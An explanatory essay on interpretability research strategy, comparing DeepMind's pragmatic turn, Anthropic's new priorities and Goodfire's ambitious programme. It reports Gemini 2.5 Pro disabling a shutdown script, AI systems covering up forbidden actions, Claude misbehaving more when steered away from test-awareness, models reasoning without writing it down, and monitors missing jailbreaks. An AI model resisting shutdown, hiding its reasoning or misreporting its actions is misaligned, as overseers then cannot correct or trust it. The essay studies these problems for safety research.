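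Without such an explanation, the only way to find a monitor's weak points is to test for them one by one. Two probes that AlphaEvolve designed had similar overall error rates, 2.5% and 2.9%, but on a set of publicly known jailbreaks, one missed 11% of the attacks and the other missed 42%.

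## What research teams conclude about cost and priorities

Google runs its probes without knowing how Gemini recognises an attack. Interpretability teams have had to decide whether such detection is enough or whether to keep funding work on full explanations. Their decisions are useful evidence because teams know how many of their projects failed and which tools their members stopped using, which papers rarely report. But most of these researchers work for companies that release new models every few months or sell interpretability tools. Commercial pressure might lead a team to drop a slow programme that would have worked, or to defend one that won't work.

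### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team said it now chooses problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and measures its progress on concrete tasks (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

They were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own. They thought complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach because of superposition, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the way other parts of a model compensate when researchers remove one. Models had also started to reason at length and use tools over many steps, which most existing methods handle badly. Inherently interpretable models showed no sign of becoming efficient enough for the most capable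 systems. That last reason is a little weaker now, since Steerling-8B lost only a little efficiency, though it is much less interpretable than a weight-sparse network.

The team's experience with SAEs strongly influenced the decision. For the first half of 2024 it tried to make dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, and it succeeded, but nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. The researchers learned far more once they tried to use the dictionaries. Nanda summed up the result in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He said SAEs are good for generating unexpected hypotheses, but probes and steering work better when researchers already know which concept they want. The team concluded that the field was putting too much effort into SAEs. This conclusion is fairly credible because it reflects poorly on a year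 of the team's own work.

Its favourite example of the new approach came from Anthropic, a competitor. When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from the idea that it was being tested, its rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another gave them a steering direction at least as good as any from SAEs. The example is less impressive in hindsight because similar steering had little effect on a later Claude model's behaviour.

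### Proxy tasks

Nanda and colleagues recommend starting from a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help if achieved, such as stopping future models from acting differently when tested. Researchers can't work on future models, so they need a proxy task that they can measure on a current model. The result should change their minds about whether they are getting closer to the goal.

One project the team supervised dealt with training data that contains an unwanted cue. For example, every training example might contain hints that the model is in a training environment, and it may be impossible to remove them all. The proxy task was to train a model on data with such a cue in every example and, without changing the data, keep the model from learning to use it. Several ideas failed, but ablating the directions for the unwanted concept during training worked. Marks had raised a similar problem,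 in which the right and wrong explanations both fit the training examples.

A proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark of such cases and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

The team still allows curiosity-driven research, but aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working. In one such project, researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could continue these sentences quite well, which suggested that it was able to backtrack but failed to start doing so at the right points. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only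 to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

This example partly answers a complaint in *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post that criticises the change of course. The post argues that interpretability work takes extra effort and then has to compete with methods that never look inside the model, so only work that scores well survives, whether or not it produces understanding. That is a real danger when the task is detection or steering, but a smaller one when the task is to predict the result of a new experiment, as it was here. The post also claims that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) fail both as explanations and as tools. That is too harsh, because NLAs helped Anthropic find faulty training examples behind Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian.

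### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. It had long tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, but no longer only at the level of individual components.

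One reason to pursue interpretability is that Claude and other AI systems have recently attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

The two companies' agreement is weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would be, because the teams follow each other's work closely and both have models to assess before release. They also disagree about how to do the research. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. One project he supervised began with a vague question: what is "the Assistant", the character a chatbot plays? The researchers tried things for a month or two before they noticed that the largest source of variation in their data seemed to track how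 assistant-like the model was. That finding gave them their first testable questions, such as whether keeping a model high along that direction of variation makes it harder to jailbreak.

A strict two-week limit might have ended that project. DeepMind's researchers accept that looser rules suit Lindsey's team, which, unlike most researchers, is among the first to study the internals of new Claude models and can expect to find something interesting.

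### Models that write down less of their reasoning

The simplest way to find out why a model did something is to read the reasoning it wrote before acting. DeepMind's team recommends trying this first, and its study of shutdown shows why. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when it was told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion over two instructions it couldn't both follow. The researchers didn't need to examine the model's activations. They added that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model then always complied.

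This works only if the model writes down its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with this ability may still write out its reasoning when it can, so neither result shows that the models hide anything in ordinary use. But Anthropic and OpenAI are both reporting a weakness in their own products, which is a reason to take the trend seriously.

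It also changes how interpretability tools compare with simpler methods. They have often performed worse than reading and prompting. If reading becomes less informative, they become more valuable even if they don't improve, though not necessarily good enough. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a second-hand Chinese summary of Lindsey's update, reports that Anthropic considers activation monitoring too unreliable to be its main defence, though it can already catch problems that other monitoring misses.

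### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, replied to the pragmatic turn with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that the ambitious programme is far from dead, and that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that match the model more rigorously. His first argument is that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what a model is doing, especially when several explanations predict the same behaviour.

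Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and they usually check the result by asking the model questions about it. But a model that still has the knowledge can give the same wrong answers as one that has lost it. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models that others had trained to forget facts about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so somebody might be able to bring it back. Shone and Dunlap didn't need a complete account of any model to discover this, so their result supports looking at mechanisms more than it supports reverse-engineering everything.

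Understanding why a monitor works might also stay useful for longer than a test score. A company with that understanding can check whether the same mechanism exists in its next model. With only the score, it has to start testing again, and it may not know which new cases to test.

Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* expresses confidence that researchers can build the tools to make the most advanced AI systems understandable, and hope that they will do so before superintelligent models are in wide use. Cammarata is optimistic because, if most neurons are already legible, researchers can go straight to experiments on the model itself.

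Supporters can also cite older research that proved useful in ways nobody had planned. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an article on a Stanford University website, points out that the discovery of the circuit for completing repeated sequences led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. In 2013, a new way of visualising an image network helped its inventors build the best classifier of the time. Both advances made models more capable, which doesn't necessarily make them safer.

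Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that ambitious work could succeed with enough time and investment. They call it one bet among several and want researchers to judge it by what it achieves on tasks. Nanda has become more pessimistic than this position suggests. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

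OpenAI also seems interested in the ambitious approach. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in late 2026 about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

The talks show that a leading developer considers the research potentially valuable, but a buyer's interest is poor evidence that the scientific claims are true. OpenAI might want Goodfire's staff or tools even if Cammarata is only partly right. Goodfire also had an interest in making its strongest claims persuasive when it published them in October and November.

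The sceptics' objections are more informative than the negotiations. inneratom-ai's point about larger models and testingthewaters's point about unfamiliar text both limit what Goodfire can promise a buyer, though neither shows that the neurons are illegible. The most useful support for Goodfire comes from Shone and Dunlap, who have less to gain from its success.

### The goal for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that nobody can stop the progress of AI but people can still influence the order in which things happen. He wanted interpretability to mature before models became overwhelmingly powerful, and Anthropic aimed for it to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

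Progress towards this goal is hard to measure without a list of a production model's real problems, but deliberately planted problems give some idea. Even with an NLA, agents without the training data usually failed to find the hidden motive planted in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Probes do much better when developers know what they are looking for, but the probe chosen for Gemini still missed many disguised attacks.

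With at most a year left, the goal looks achievable only for narrow, well-defined problems. Anthropic's new priorities align its research more closely with the goal, since the team now works more directly on detection. They also suggest that the company no longer expects a complete account of its models in time to help.

### Handing the work to AI agents

The main resource interpretability has required is skilled people's time. Kimi K3's neurons have about 500 million positive and negative extremes to label. At ten minutes each, labeling them would take 42,000 years of full-time work. Wiblin estimates that the whole field has hundreds of people, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that only 30 to 60 full-time researchers were doing pragmatic interpretability that year. Even 500 people would need more than 80 years to label this one model, which would be obsolete long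 before they finished.

AI agents could make such a project possible, which is why Cammarata's plan depends on running experiments "at agentic scale". Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as a research orientation separate from the pragmatic and ambitious ones, though both camps use it. DeepMind's team counts investigations that agents can carry out among the field's successes.

Agents have made the most progress in labelling. Goodfire's agents wrote neuron descriptions that scored 95% on detection, the easiest test. In Shone and Dunlap's study, either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose which neurons to use as detectors, based on the neurons' descriptions, the texts that activate them and the words they promote. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

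Agents are worse at finding which parts of a model cause a behaviour. In Anthropic's test with groups of similar-looking features, Claude Opus 4.7 did only moderately better than guessing, even with information about the features' connections. Sina reports that Anthropic's agents have since made early progress in locating the components behind some alignment problems, but gives no success rate. There are even fewer measured results for complete circuits, so it is too early to say how much of that work agents can take over.

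### Explanations that no person has checked

Agents can produce explanations much faster than people can check them. A person could check a random sample of 1,000 neuron descriptions in about a month, at ten minutes each. If 100 were wrong, the error rate across all the model's descriptions would probably be between 8 and 12%. That is a useful estimate of average quality, but it is very little help in detecting rare dangers. If 50 of the 500 million descriptions concealed something dangerous, the sample would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any of them.

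Using another model to check doesn't fully solve this, because the two models may share blind spots. Automatic scores can also mislead, as Bricken and colleagues found with their shuffled network. A description may also be accurate only for the cases the agents examined. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence in the top 3% and bottom 3% of their activations, and that descriptions become less precise as activations get weaker.

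The agent itself may also be untrustworthy. Models that have tried to cover up forbidden actions might also give misleading reports about another model or a copy of themselves. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking for explanations that predict something a simple program can measure, such as how the probability of a word changes when someone removes a neuron. A confident but false explanation would then fail the test, whoever wrote it. Researchers could also include some deliberately wrong descriptions and see how many the checking model catches. But nobody has a measurement that would settle a claim such as "this model has no mechanism for deception".

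### Disagreements about facts and about strategy

The clearest factual dispute is about superposition. DeepMind's team lists it among the main obstacles to reverse-engineering, but Cammarata thinks the field misread the original evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image network in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. They took this as evidence that the network stored "car" there for later layers to recover. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit like it. Researchers could settle much of this by searching current language models for such circuits. But if Linsefors is right that features overlap in the residual stream and not in the neurons, Cammarata could be right about the neurons, and the connections between them could still be as tangled as DeepMind's team fears.

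How well agents can explain circuits is also an empirical question, and the answer could change within months. DeepMind's team judged the effort required when people still did most of the work. If agents can trace circuits reliably and somebody finds a good way to check them, a complete account of a model might become feasible. If their explanations are unreliable, running more agents would mostly produce more errors to find.

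Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same results. Nanda and colleagues want their work to pay off within about ten years, and they give extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five, because they think they can make the most difference in that case. Someone who expects AGI in thirty years could agree with everything they say about SAEs and still work on reverse-engineering for a decade. Their recommendation is also for the next researcher who joins the field, so they could still want some people to continue the ambitious work.

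Cammarata and DeepMind's team now agree that building ever more accurate dictionaries is not the way to make progress. DeepMind's team gave up the approach because better reconstruction didn't improve results on tasks. Cammarata rejects it because he thinks the original neurons were readable all along.
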